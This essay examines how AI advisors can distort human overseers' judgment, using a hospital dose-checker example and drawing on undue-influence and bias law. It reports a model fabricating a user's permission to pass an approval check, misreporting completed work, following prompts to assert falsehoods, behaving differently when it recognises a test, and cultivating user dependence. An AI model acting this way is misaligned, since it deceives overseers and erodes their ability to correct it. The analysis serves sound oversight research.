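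A hospital could make matters worse by tuning its assistant on whether officers accept its recommendations. Tired officers accept recommendations easily, as the 97% approval rate among Claude Code users suggests. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which weak oversight becomes part of the training signal. An unsafe proposal would count as a success if an inattentive officer approved it.

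### Agreeing with the overseer

The usual name for this agreeableness is sycophancy. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* defines it as bending an assessment to match the conclusion the user seems to want. Agreement alone is not sycophancy, because the user may be right. Nor is tailoring an answer to the user's circumstances, because they should affect the answer.

Its main example is *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit in Illinois. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability insurance claim and later asked her lawyer to reopen it. The lawyer refused, explaining that she had signed a release. Dela Torre uploaded the reply to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being gaslighted, and ChatGPT said yes. She fired her lawyers, and the insurer's complaint alleges that ChatGPT drafted a motion to reopen the case, followed by dozens of other filings. These are one side's allegations, and a single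 case is little evidence of how common the problem is. But people often ask colleagues similarly loaded questions, such as "This is ready to go out on Friday, isn't it?"

Sycophancy can affect an overseer's decision by making them more confident in an opinion they already hold. Suppose an officer who leans towards approval reads a briefing that leans the same way and goes from 80% sure to 95% sure. The extra confidence takes the officer past the threshold for approval, but the weight of advice can't measure this effect if the officer's first risk estimate already matched the assistant's.

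### Commercial aims and instructions

Companies also choose between versions of a model according to what users like. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after it proved too sycophantic. According to the company's explanation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, automated tests had generally looked good and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company also found that the model's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

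Nippon alleges a more deliberate motive, that OpenAI programmed ChatGPT to keep people talking so the company could collect training data. Stanford Law School also quotes a preliminary report from the UN's scientific panel on AI, published in July 2026, which describes chatbots using flattery to prolong interactions.

This motive is weaker for a tool that briefs professionals. A hospital gains nothing from long chats with its software and loses a great deal from a bad approval. But buyers also want speed, and the Home Office measured its asylum tool partly by the minutes it saved. A briefing that raises a doubt takes the reader longer to deal with, so a vendor that competes on minutes saved may end up producing briefings that raise fewer doubts.

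The slant can also come from whoever configures the assistant. Businesses give a model standing instructions through a "system prompt", which the reader of a briefing may never see. If the team that wants its change released writes that prompt, the assistant may serve the team more than the officer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that in testing, Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to follow system prompts that told it to assert things it knew to be false, when it judged the falsehoods to be low in harm. Understating a risk in a dose checker would not be low in harm, but a model that misjudges the risk might also misjudge the harm of understating it.

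In July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which steering a model towards objectives users didn't ask for, without telling them, could count as deception. The statement is mainly about state AI laws and doesn't mention sycophancy, so Stanford Law School presents its application to engagement-seeking chatbots as an inference. Whether anyone intended the slant can matter in law, but it misleads the officer equally either way.

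### Briefing on its own work

The hospital's agent and its assistant may well be built on the same model. If so, the model is effectively reviewing its own work and may favour it. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether Claude models grade a transcript more generously when told that Claude wrote it. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a measurable preference. For Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, the effect was less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale, which would matter only in close cases.

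That is encouraging, but the test measures only the effect of a label. A model can also miss the kinds of mistakes it makes itself, without favouring anyone. If the agent overlooked the need to test children's doses, an assistant built on the same model may overlook it too, even if the work is labelled as somebody else's.

Developers also train agents to complete tasks, which gives the agents an incentive to describe work as complete. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for training episodes in which a model's final report contradicted what it had done. On a shared set of tasks, the classifier flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. It flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are presumably higher. It would probably miss a report that merely left something out.

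While monitoring its internal traffic, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 had tried to delete a computing job to free capacity for an experiment. A check required the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied a quotation in which the user gave permission, but the user had never written it. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal. This should only partly reassure an overseer, because a model can misstate what a person approved simply in order to finish a task.

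### What current tests find

Anthropic tests for sycophancy mainly with an automated audit. One AI model plays an investigator and puts the model under test through about 4,100 sessions of simulated scenarios. An AI judge then grades the transcripts on several dozen traits, including sycophancy, defined as unprompted and excessive praise, agreement or contrition. Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than previous models. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 also reports markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, although discouraging or moralizing responses were slightly more common.

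These results suggest that developers can reduce sycophancy, even if they can't eliminate it. But the increase in discouraging responses points to a risk of overcorrecting. An assistant that finds something alarming in every change is no more useful to the officer than one that praises every change, because neither helps the officer tell safe changes from unsafe ones.

It is less clear how far the audit's results apply to briefings. An assistant can avoid all praise and apology and still report a 12% risk as 5% to a reader who hopes to approve. Anthropic cautions that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, and that the audit has limited coverage of very long interactions, where dependence would have the most time to develop.

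Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, examines the audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, an analysis of the model's internal workings linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Sycophancy in real use may therefore be higher than the audit suggests.

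Tests for manipulation are further from the officer's situation. One evaluation measures how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. Anthropic tested a variant of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training, and it scored within the range the company associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. But the company called the result inconclusive, because the test had become too easy to distinguish between strong models and the targets were simulated people. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a similar variant of that model was slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1.

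These scores measure how well a model can influence people when asked to, so they are weak evidence of whether an ordinary briefing will be slanted. Developers also test whether models can pursue a hidden aim while doing assigned work. But an advisor can slant a risk estimate towards what its reader wants without a hidden aim or much persuasive skill.

### An advisor that can only talk

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, argues that an AI that can only give advice is safe when it gives a single answer, since the person is free to ignore it. Oberman argues that it may not be safe over a long relationship, because its messages can change how often the person follows the next one.

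In Oberman's model, reliance is the probability that the person does what the advisor directs in a given round. Otherwise they do what they would have done anyway. Reliance changes by a simple rule:

next reliance = (1 − decay) × current reliance + cultivation × (1 − current reliance)

Decay is the share of reliance that fades each round. Cultivation is how strongly a message builds reliance, and it is high for messages that flatter or encourage dependence. The last factor slows the growth of reliance as the person has less independence left to lose.

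Suppose the officer's reliance starts at 0.10, the assistant's messages have a cultivation of 0.10, and decay is 0.02. After one round, reliance is 0.98 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90, or 0.188. It passes 0.5 after seven rounds and levels off near 0.83, where growth and decay balance. If the assistant stopped cultivating after the seventh round, reliance would take another 83 rounds to fall back to 0.10. These numbers only illustrate the rule, and real values could be very different.

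Whether an advisor benefits from cultivating reliance depends on what it is rewarded for. Oberman assumes that it is rewarded with approval, and that people who already defer to it rate the same answer higher. In each round, the advisor can send the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance. Building reliance lowers its approval in that round but raises it a little in every later round.

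In the paper's example, a cultivating message immediately lowers approval by 0.1 units and raises reliance from 0 to 0.01, and reliance does not decay. Each later round then brings an extra 0.01 units of approval, which the advisor discounts by 5% per round. In a fifteen-round session, a cultivating message in the first round adds a discounted total of 0.097 over the fourteen later rounds. That is less than the 0.1 lost, so the best policy is never to cultivate. A sixteenth round raises the total to 0.102, which makes cultivating worthwhile.

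Harm doesn't jump at that point. Oberman's formulas imply that the best policy in a sixteen-round session includes only one cultivating message, which leaves reliance at 0.01. In a relationship with no end, the best policy is to cultivate for 64 rounds, until the person follows the advice about 47% of the time, and to give helpful answers from then on. Fifteen rounds isn't a safe length in general, because if messages built reliance twice as fast, the switch would come between six and seven rounds.

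The example may be too optimistic in assuming that building dependence lowers approval at first, because research on sycophancy suggests that people often prefer flattering answers immediately. If approval doesn't fall, the advisor gains by cultivating dependence in any session with at least one round to come. However, a developer who trains a model only on ratings of single answers gives it no direct incentive to build dependence for the sake of later ratings. The argument applies better to systems that companies optimise for long-term satisfaction or repeat use.

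### Caps and resets

Oberman compares three safeguards. The weakest is to check at deployment that reliance is low and that no single message can shift behaviour by more than the current level of reliance. Every message passes this check automatically, even if reliance keeps growing.

A cap is a limit on reliance that the conversation cannot change. The hospital might approximate one by having the officer decide a fixed share of changes without a briefing. A cap limits how much control the person can lose from then on, but it does not undo past harm, and the advisor may still have an incentive to push reliance up to the limit. Even a low cap can permit large losses if mistakes are irreversible. In one of the paper's examples, an advisor with reliance capped at 5% directs the person every round towards an inescapable bad state. After fourteen rounds, the person is more likely than not to be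 trapped there. If each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, the expected loss is 31% of everything the person could have achieved alone.

A reset returns reliance to a starting level after a fixed number of rounds. If sessions are short enough, the advisor never gains enough from building reliance to make up for what it gives up to build it, so it has no incentive to do so. But reliance can still grow within a session if the advisor builds it quickly, and a reset doesn't undo past harm.

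Oberman's description of the reset as a memory wipe makes it sound easier than it is, because the hospital can erase the assistant's memory of the officer but not the officer's habit of trusting the assistant. Oberman allows for users who already trust the assistant when each session begins, and the reset is much less effective for them. Moving officers between systems might work better, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation for a separate reason, to protect attention.

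### What the model leaves out

The model's most important limitation for oversight is that the person in it can only obey the advice or ignore it. Oberman gives the example of a driver who hears a recommended turn, infers that there must be traffic ahead and chooses a different route. The model leaves out cases like this, in which advice informs a person's independent judgment instead of replacing it.

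The model also represents reliance as a single number, although an officer might trust the assistant on code and distrust it on children's doses. It omits changes in what people want, a topic left to future work. In the model, reliance responds to what the advisor says, not to whether the advice turned out to be right, so an officer who caught the assistant in a serious error would go on relying on it almost as before.

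The worked example, where helpful answers build no reliance, is in tension with Oberman's opening illustration, in which someone stops checking driving directions because the assistant is usually right. If helpful answers do build reliance, the advisor can make people dependent by helping them, and a rule against manipulative messages would not stop reliance from growing.

### Evidence of growing dependence

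Oberman proves what an approval-seeking advisor would do under certain assumptions, but the evidence that people's reliance really grows this way is patchier. Some of the best evidence concerns approval fatigue. In Anthropic's controlled study, testers became much less likely to stop a dangerous command as a session went on. Nobody was flattering them, so repetition alone seems able to cause some of the decline that Oberman attributes to cultivation.

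Loss of skill is an older worry. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. They review studies that link sustained AI use to fading skills, reduced vigilance and weaker critical thinking. They also describe software developers who feel "cognitively distant" from the code they have to review. Newcomers may be worse off, because if they learn the job with an AI advisor, they may never develop the skills that an experienced officer could lose.

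Some of this evidence is weak. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that doesn't show that those people's judgment got worse. Researchers can also more easily show that people think less while using a tool than that they can no longer think without it. An overseer needs the ability to think independently more than constant practice at it, though it is unclear how long the ability lasts without practice.

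Mitchell and colleagues also describe a study by Sharma and colleagues of "disempowerment patterns" in real conversations with Claude. Users rated these conversations favourably even though their beliefs, values or actions became less well aligned with reality. This fits Oberman's assumption that dependence and approval go together, but it doesn't show that the AI cultivated the dependence to win approval. People who already want to hand over their decisions may be more grateful for the help. Either way, a developer who relied on those ratings would reward conversations that leave users less well aligned with reality.

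### When more reliance is the right response

People may rely more on AI because AI has improved. Refusing to follow better advice would be stubborn, and in a hospital it could be dangerous. Oberman partly accepts this argument by giving an advisor credit in the accounting when it actually helps. Oberman also acknowledges that caps limit good influence along with bad, and that resets erase valuable memory and continuity. The remaining objection is that a person who depends on a helpful advisor has no protection if it stops being helpful.

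That risk is acceptable for most purposes, because few people need to be able to navigate without a map. It is more serious for an overseer, whom the hospital employs for the times when the advice is wrong.

The level of reliance alone doesn't show whether the officer relies too much on the assistant. Suppose both estimate risks without slant, and their errors are independent. The most accurate combined estimate gives the assistant's estimate a weight of s² ÷ (s² + a²), where s is the officer's typical error and a is the assistant's. If both errors are 1, the weight is 0.5 and the combined estimate has a typical error of 0.71. If the assistant's error halves, the weight should rise to 0.8, and the combined error falls to 0.45.

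Now suppose the assistant stays the same, but the officer loses practice and their own error doubles. The correct weight is again 0.8, so the officer is right to rely on the assistant more, but the combined error rises to 0.89. Somebody who tracked only how closely the officer followed the assistant would see the same increase in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, the hospital would have to test how well the officer judges changes without the assistant.

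## When does the law call influence over another person's decision undue?

The doctrine of undue influence allows a court to undo a gift or contract when one person's influence displaced another's free and informed will. English judges developed it for cases where a court must decide whether a person's judgment was really their own. A hospital can test how its safety officer evaluates changes without the assistant, but a court often has little more than a signature to go on, and the person who signed may be dead. The doctrine belongs to equity, a body of rules that judges built up to correct unfair results under the ordinary common law.

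In *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords decided eight appeals about wives who had mortgaged their interest in the family home to secure their husbands' debts. Lord Nicholls observed that people constantly try to influence one another's decisions. Influence alone is lawful, so a court examines how the person came to want the transaction. Influence is undue when the resulting consent "ought not fairly to be treated as the expression of a person's free will". Lord Nicholls thought a more precise definition impossible, because people gain and use influence in too many ways.

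### Actual and presumed undue influence

Someone who alleges *actual* undue influence must prove that it happened, as Ms Thorne did in the High Court of Australia's *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017). She had moved to Australia to marry Mr Kennedy, a property developer worth at least $18 million, and had no job or home of her own there. Shortly before the wedding, Kennedy told her it would not go ahead unless she signed an agreement that would give her nothing if they separated within three years. She signed four days before the ceremony.

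The majority considered how far Thorne's situation limited her ability to assess her alternatives and choose between them. Another person's will must make someone's judgment "markedly sub-standard", but it need not reduce them to an automaton. The trial judge had listed six circumstances, including Thorne's reliance on Kennedy "for all things", and the High Court held that the judge did not have to say how much weight each one carried.

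When undue influence is *presumed*, the weaker party does not have to prove it. Allen (2022) recounts the leading case, *Allcard v Skinner* (1887). A wealthy young woman joined an Anglican sisterhood, took a vow of poverty and gave the Mother Superior money and railway stock. The Court of Appeal found no excessive pressure, and the superior had kept nothing for personal use. The judges still presumed undue influence, because the superior had religious authority over the woman, who could not seek outside advice without the superior's consent. The woman lost her claim only because, after leaving, she waited six years to ask for her property back.

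In *Johnson v. Buttress* (1936), the High Court of Australia extended the presumption well beyond convents. John Buttress was a 67-year-old labourer who could not read or write. A few months after his wife died, he gave his cottage, which was almost everything he owned, to Mary Johnson, a relative of his wife who had been kind to them both. Johnson took him to her own solicitor, whose clerk checked that he knew he was giving the cottage away but did not point out that he would have nothing left to live on. Chief Justice Latham accepted that nobody had proved misconduct by Johnson, but she lost because she could not show that Buttress had decided freely.

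Justice Dixon reasoned that the stronger party should have to show this because that party usually knows more about the circumstances and has chosen to accept the benefit. The relationship is also so close that an outsider can hardly disentangle the motives for the gift.

The presumption arises only if one party has placed trust in the other or come under their sway, and the transaction is hard to explain by ordinary motives. For some relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient, courts assume the influence existed. They do not assume it between husbands and wives, and in *Thorne* the High Court refused to assume it between engaged couples. Even a solicitor's client must point to a transaction that calls for explanation. Lord Nicholls thought it would be absurd for courts to suspect every birthday present from a child to a parent. Courts require a stronger explanation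 when the transaction is worse for the weaker party.

Judges and scholars disagree about what the presumption is for. Some see it as an ordinary inference that when a trusting person makes an otherwise inexplicable gift, the most likely cause is that somebody abused the trust. Others see it as preventive, with courts refusing to uphold such gifts without proof of a free decision in order to remove the temptation to abuse trust. In *Rescuing 'Fiduciary' Undue Influence Law in Australia?*, Bigwood (2026) argues that the majority in *Johnson* took the preventive view and that the majority in *Thorne* abandoned it without saying so.

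Bigwood discusses *Wu v Wu* (2024), in which an Australian appeal court held that *Thorne* had not changed the law. Mr Wu, who was 85, spoke little English and left financial decisions to his wife. The couple gave their home to one of their daughters, and after his wife's death Mr Wu recovered a half share. The influence had come from his wife, so it made no difference whether the daughter had known about it. Bigwood doubts that the court really applied the preventive approach, since it also found that undue influence had occurred.

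The disagreement matters for AI advisors because, if the presumption is an inference that someone misused their position, it requires someone capable of misusing it, while if the presumption is preventive, a relationship that leaves one side exposed may be enough.

### When independent advice works

Latham called independent advice the most obvious way to rebut the presumption of undue influence, though the law does not always require it. A good adviser tells the person what they are giving up and makes it more likely that the decision is their own. The adviser has to be separate from the stronger party, so Buttress's visit to Johnson's solicitor did not help Johnson rebut the presumption.

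*Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002), a case in the England and Wales Court of Appeal, shows what can go wrong without such advice. Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher in failing health, told the neighbour who looked after him, Susan Osborn, to cash in his investments and keep the money. They came to £297,005, nearly 92% of his liquid assets, and cashing them in exposed him to almost £50,000 in tax. Osborn asked only whether he was sure, and never told him the total or mentioned the tax.

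The trial judge found that Pritler retained much of his formidable intellect and intended the gift. The Court of Appeal set the gift aside because the law required "full, free and informed thought" and he lacked the information. Much software relies on the same safeguard as Osborn did, which is to ask "Are you sure?" If the hospital's approval screen shows that question but not the fact that nobody tested children's doses, the officer's second click adds very little to the first.

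Full information does not always rule out undue influence either. Thorne's independent solicitor told her in writing and in person not to sign, and Thorne understood the advice to be that this was the worst agreement the solicitor had ever seen. The High Court treated her decision to sign despite that advice as evidence *for* undue influence. Lord Nicholls had already explained in *Etridge* that a person may fully understand a transaction and still enter it under someone else's influence.

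Stevens (2025) goes further in *UKSC on undue influence*, a message to fellow lawyers, arguing that a person's persistence with a plainly bad deal after a lawyer has explained it is probably the best sign of undue influence a lender will ever get. That seems right for cases as extreme as Thorne's, but people also ignore sound advice because they are generous or stubborn, or because they know something the adviser doesn't. The appeal court that ruled against Thorne thought she had simply accepted that Kennedy's money was for his children.

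Banks need a rule they can apply without investigating their customers' marriages, so *Etridge* set minimum steps. A solicitor must meet the wife face to face, without her husband present, explain the documents and the risks, and make clear that she can refuse. Lord Bingham expected these steps to remove almost all the risk that a husband had misled his wife, but only to reduce the risk that he had coerced her.

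In June 2025, the UK Supreme Court applied the same protection to joint loans if more than a trivial part pays off one partner's debts (*Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank*, discussed in Hill, *Undue Influence*, 2025). But *Box ticking justice* (2025) calls the protection an illusion and suggests that banks should learn from their work against financial crime.

### California's four factors

California has written the doctrine into statute, mainly to address financial abuse of elderly and dependent adults. Its Welfare and Institutions Code defines undue influence as excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will and leads to an unfair result. Courts must consider four factors, each with some counterpart in the hospital.

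| Factor | What courts consider | The dose checker |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Age, illness, distress, isolation or dependence, and whether the influencer knew or should have known | The officer is a capable professional, but is short of time and depends on the assistant to know what the test logs contain |
| Apparent authority | Status as a relative, carer, lawyer, spiritual adviser or expert | The briefing reads like an expert's report and gives a precise risk of 2% |
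| Tactics | Control over information or contact with others, affection, intimidation, haste, secrecy | The briefing omits the gap in testing and labels one option "recommended" |
| Fairness of the result | Financial loss, departure from earlier intentions, value received in return | The officer loses nothing, and patients bear the risk |

The Code adds that an unfair result alone does not prove undue influence. The same applies to oversight, because an unsafe approval may come from honest but wrong advice. The Code's reference to earlier intentions is also useful. If an officer wrote "refuse unless somebody tests children's doses" on Monday and approved the untested change on Tuesday, the hospital can ask why the officer departed from that intention.

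### How much of the doctrine fits the dose checker?

The legal ideas of trust and dependence apply fairly easily to an AI advisor. Courts look at the actual relationship, so an officer who has stopped opening the test logs because the assistant summarises them could plausibly count as relying on it in the legal sense. Buttress depended on others in business matters because he was illiterate, and an officer who must decide from one page in ten minutes is dependent in a narrower way.

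The law's concern with superior knowledge fits the assistant even better. Dixon required the giver to be able to judge freely and to know as much as the person receiving the gift. The assistant has processed every log, while the officer has seen only what the assistant selected. Dixon's point about tangled motives also applies, because an officer who has read the 2% estimate cannot easily say what they would have concluded without it.

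The element of an unfair transaction is harder to apply to an AI advisor's influence. In *Etridge*, Lord Nicholls noted that undue influence does not strictly require disadvantage, but that the question seldom arises without it. The officer gives nothing away by approving a change. If the change is unsafe, the loss falls on patients who took no part in the decision, and if it is safe, nobody has reason to complain. A doctrine that depends on somebody noticing a bad deal will therefore miss most compromised judgments, including many that matter for the next decision.

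A better equivalent is an approval that the evidence does not explain. People give presents out of affection, but a safety officer is supposed to approve changes because the evidence shows they are safe. Suppose a careful reader of the logs and the hospital's own records, without the assistant's assessment, would be 82% sure that a change is safe. That is below the hospital's 90% bar, so the approval depends on the assistant's assessment adding real evidence, and it is reasonable to expect somebody to show that it does.

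The doctrine also concerns private dealings, chiefly gifts and contracts, and does not treat them all alike. Trusts and Estates' *Led but not driven* reports that in *Re MacDougall* (2026) the English High Court kept the rules for wills separate from those for lifetime gifts, so a relationship that raises a presumption of undue influence for a gift may not be enough to invalidate a will. The judgment ran to 143 pages and covered transactions over some 15 years, which suggests how slow such an inquiry can be.

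An officer who approves something exercises authority on behalf of others. Thorne could have chosen to give up her own money, but an officer has no right to waive the protection that patients get from independent review. The remedies also differ, because a court can order the return of a cottage, but withdrawing an approval does nothing for a child who has already received an overdose. Public decisions have their own legal tests, for bias, misleading briefings and improper delegation, which depend less on whether somebody took advantage of the person who signed.

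In all these cases, a person exerted the influence, and a language model may have neither the conscience nor the will that the judges referred to. Bowen, one of the appeal judges in *Allcard*, described the presumption as a fetter on the recipient's conscience, and the *Thorne* majority referred to the effect of another person's will.

That obstacle is smaller than it looks, because courts have often intervened without finding a guilty mind. The Mother Superior in *Allcard* had gained nothing personally, and the daughter in *Wu* could lose half the house without having known of her mother's influence. The obstacle remains on the inferential view, since Lord Nicholls described the inference in *Etridge* as one that the stronger party "preferred his own interests". An assistant that understates risks because its training rewarded agreeable answers hasn't obviously preferred its own interests.

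### Influence through a machine

Paterson and Bant (2026) write in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions* that AI services can give people expert, personalised advice and use data about them to improve their decisions. In private law, the same services raise the possibility of undue influence on users' choices. But courts have generally applied the doctrine between humans, and AI is not sentient and pursues human-defined purposes without understanding.

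They describe the concern as undue influence "via AI". That wording fits a view of the system as a channel for somebody's influence, like a letter or a messenger. A court could then examine the people who set the system's purposes without having to decide whether software has a will. In the hospital, those people might be the vendor who built the assistant or the team who wrote its standing instructions.

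Marco Rizzi and Natalie Skead have already explored applying undue influence, alongside new regulation, to contracts that algorithms help to form (*Journal of Equity*, volume 14, part 3). They argued that people rely on algorithms because algorithms seem trustworthy, and that this reliance can keep people from making a fully informed decision of their own. Like Paterson and Bant, they were mainly interested in people who make decisions about their own affairs, so applying the doctrine to an overseer who decides for others would extend it further.

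### Does anybody have to intend the influence?

Scholars have proposed several ways to apply the law when the advisor has no human mind. One is to judge the system by its behavior. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, describes work by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin that treats AI systems as "risky agents without intentions". Their approach replaces mental state with objective standards of conduct, so a court would compare what the assistant does with what the law expects of someone in that role.

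An assistant's behaviour can reveal a slant. If its errors were equally likely to overstate or understate risk, the chance of ten in a row understating it would be about 1 in 1,000. A hospital that found such a run could reasonably stop treating it as bad luck.

But a run of errors does not show what caused it. The assistant's estimates might be optimistic because its developer rewarded approvals, or because it learned from the hospital's old test reports, which were optimistic themselves. Anyone inferring a purpose from the pattern needs other evidence to choose between these explanations. And courts in undue influence cases usually examine one transaction, so there may be no pattern to find. Objective standards don't require proof of purpose, but someone still has to set the standard, and one that treated every mistaken estimate as undue influence would fail to distinguish wrong advice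 from compromised judgment.

Another approach attributes the intention to the people who deploy the system. Bant's earlier work on corporate fault supports a similar view. She argues that a company's intentions can be found in the systems, policies and practices it adopts. If a vendor tunes an assistant on how often officers accept its recommendations, sees that the assistant has begun to leave out bad news and keeps it running, the vendor can reasonably be said to intend the result.

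An AI advisor's slant often has no single author who intended it. Raters who slightly preferred agreeable answers, a developer who trained on their ratings and a hospital that wanted shorter briefings could together produce a slant that none of them wanted. The hospital may also be the deployer, in which case it would be answerable for influencing its own officer. That makes little sense as a private claim, although it fairly describes who is responsible.

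Marks would avoid most of this by imposing fiduciary duties, which require someone to act in another's interests, as a solicitor must for a client. An older proposal to treat digital platforms as "information fiduciaries" never took hold in law. Marks thinks it failed because platforms had no defined purpose, users did not meaningfully delegate anything to them, and users' vulnerability did not come from trust. Companies now market AI systems as advisors and therapists, which creates the conditions that platforms lacked.

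In Marks's scheme, the duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality fall on the company that deploys the system and cover only the tasks the system took on. Whether they arise depends on how the company designs and markets the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how people rely on it. Loyalty would rule out kickbacks and exploiting users' emotional reliance. Care would require competence suited to the task, and confidentiality would protect what users disclose. Companies could not use their terms of service to avoid these duties, and courts could start applying them without new legislation.

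*Johnson* gives this some support, since Dixon said there that a person in a position of influence must use it only in the interest of the person who depends on them. A duty of care would also cover careless omissions that nobody intended. However, the proposal is written for vulnerable users, and it is unclear whether the dose checker's vendor would owe loyalty to the officer, the hospital or the patients. The officer wants a quick, clear briefing, the hospital wants changes released, and patients want somebody to look for reasons to refuse a change. A vendor that faithfully served the officer's wishes could weaken the officer's oversight. Some scholars of undue influence would avoid fiduciary language altogether. Bigwood quotes Peter Birks and Chin Nyuk Yin, who warned that such a complex term "can only confuse" the subject.

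Much of this dispute is about who should pay or take the blame. A hospital deciding whether to release a change has the narrower problem of judging whether the officer's approval is good evidence that the change is safe. It can do that without settling what anyone intended, so the preventive version of the doctrine suits it best.

### What a hospital could borrow

The most useful rule to borrow from the law is the shift in the burden of proof. Normally, anyone who doubts an approval has to show what was wrong with it. The hospital could reverse this when both the officer relied heavily on the assistant and the approval is hard to explain from the evidence on file. The team that wants the release would then have to show that the officer had the material facts and good grounds to approve. The burden should not fall on the officer alone, because the rule protects the officer, who may not have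 noticed any influence.

Both conditions matter, as they do in court. Suppose the assistant has distorted the officer's judgment in 10 of every 100 approvals, and 8 of those 10 are hard to explain from the file, as are 9 of the 90 sound ones. If the hospital asks for an explanation only when an approval is hard to explain from the file, it asks 17 times instead of 100.

Suppose that changes with a sound approval are 98% likely to be safe, while a bent approval gives no information about safety, so those changes are only 80% likely to be safe. The average across all 100 approvals is about 96%, well above the hospital's bar, but among the 17 it is 89.5%, just below the bar. The hospital would be right to hold those 17 releases until it gets an explanation, even though most of them are probably safe and more than half of the approvals were sound. These figures are invented, and a less accurate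 trigger would delay more good changes for less benefit.

The other safeguard to borrow is advice from a separate source. A pharmacist or a second AI system could give it, but the team behind the change should not, just as Johnson's solicitor should not have been the one to advise Buttress. The second adviser needs the original logs, because anyone who works from the assistant's briefing will miss what it leaves out. The officer must also be free to consult that adviser without asking the team or the vendor for permission, a freedom the sister in *Allcard* did not have.

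A separate source can still make the same mistakes, as the second reviewers in Berger and colleagues' study often did. Two language models trained on similar data may share even more mistakes. The hospital would learn more from an adviser who has caught problems that the assistant missed than from one who merely works for a different company.

When the adviser recommends refusal and the officer approves anyway, the hospital should ask the officer for reasons. The officer may have good ones, and making every second opinion binding would just move the decision to another adviser. The officer also needs enough time to act on the advice and no reason to fear refusing. If the hospital has already announced the release date, a warning that arrives the evening before may help no more than the one Thorne received from her solicitor.

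## When does an advisor's involvement make a decision-maker appear biased?

In undue influence cases, a court must find or presume that one person's influence displaced another's will. The law of bias is less demanding, because a court can set aside the decision of a judge or public official if a reasonable observer might fear bias, even without proof of actual bias. Australian courts call this apprehended bias, and English courts call it apparent bias.

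The practical reason for the rule, according to Higgins and Levy in *Judicial Policy, Public Perception, and the Science of Decision Making*, is that courts can check outward signs of bias more easily than bias itself. Usually only the judge knows whether they were biased, and if the bias is subconscious, even the judge doesn't know. AI briefings create the same difficulty, as the Home Office's interviews with asylum officials showed.

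### Three versions of the test

Australia's test for apparent bias comes from *Ebner v Official Trustee in Bankruptcy* (2000). A judge must step aside if a fair-minded member of the public "might reasonably apprehend that the judge might not bring an impartial mind" to deciding the question. Lawyers call this the "double might" test.

Under *Porter v Magill* (2001), English courts ask whether a fair-minded and informed observer "would conclude that there was a real possibility that ...".

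Canadian courts use a test that Justice de Grandpré wrote in a 1978 dissent, in *Committee for Justice and Liberty v National Energy Board*. A decision-maker is disqualified if an informed person who thought the matter through, realistically and practically, would conclude that the decision-maker would more likely than not decide unfairly, consciously or unconsciously.

Suppose an informed observer puts the chance of bias at 20%. That would not meet a literal reading of the Canadian test, because 20% is less than even. It would probably meet the English test, which requires a real possibility of bias. The Australian test is even easier to meet, because it requires only that a reasonable observer *might* fear bias. The tests differ less in practice. Courts do not attach numbers to these phrases, and Higgins and Levy find that the law and its rationales overlap considerably across these countries.

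*Ebner* also gave Australian courts a method with two steps:

1. Name what might lead the decision-maker to decide the case other than on its merits.
2. Show the logical connection between that thing and the feared departure from the merits.

The court judges whether the fear is reasonable in all the circumstances only after these steps, so an objector can't win merely by pointing to something that looks bad. In Australia, for example, a judge who owns shares in a company involved in a case is not automatically disqualified. The objector has to explain how the outcome could affect the shares. English law automatically disqualifies a judge who has a direct financial interest.

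Courts developed these tests for decisions that affect particular people's rights, so they may never apply them to a hospital's software approvals. The hospital can still use the same reasoning to decide who should brief its safety officer.

### Advisors with something to gain

The best-known statement of the principle comes from *R v Sussex Justices* (1924), a case about an advisor. Lay magistrates convicted a motorcyclist of dangerous driving after a collision. The deputy clerk, whose job was to advise them on the law, withdrew with them while they considered the verdict. The clerk's law firm was representing the other party to the collision in a claim against the motorcyclist.

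The High Court in London quashed the conviction, even though the magistrates said they had not consulted the clerk and the court accepted that the clerk had said nothing about the case. Lord Hewart, the Lord Chief Justice, explained that justice must not only be done but "manifestly and undoubtedly be seen to be done".

In *Hot Holdings Pty Ltd v Creasy* (2002), the High Court of Australia reached the opposite result about a government briefing. Western Australia's mines minister had granted an exploration licence after reading a departmental paper that recommended doing so. Victor Miasi, an official who had initialled the paper, owned 40,000 shares in a company with an option to buy 80% of the licence. Another official's adult son also held shares. The minister knew about neither holding. A state appeal court held that the shareholdings had tainted the advice and therefore the decision.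 Mark Creasy, an unsuccessful applicant for the licence, defended that ruling in the High Court.

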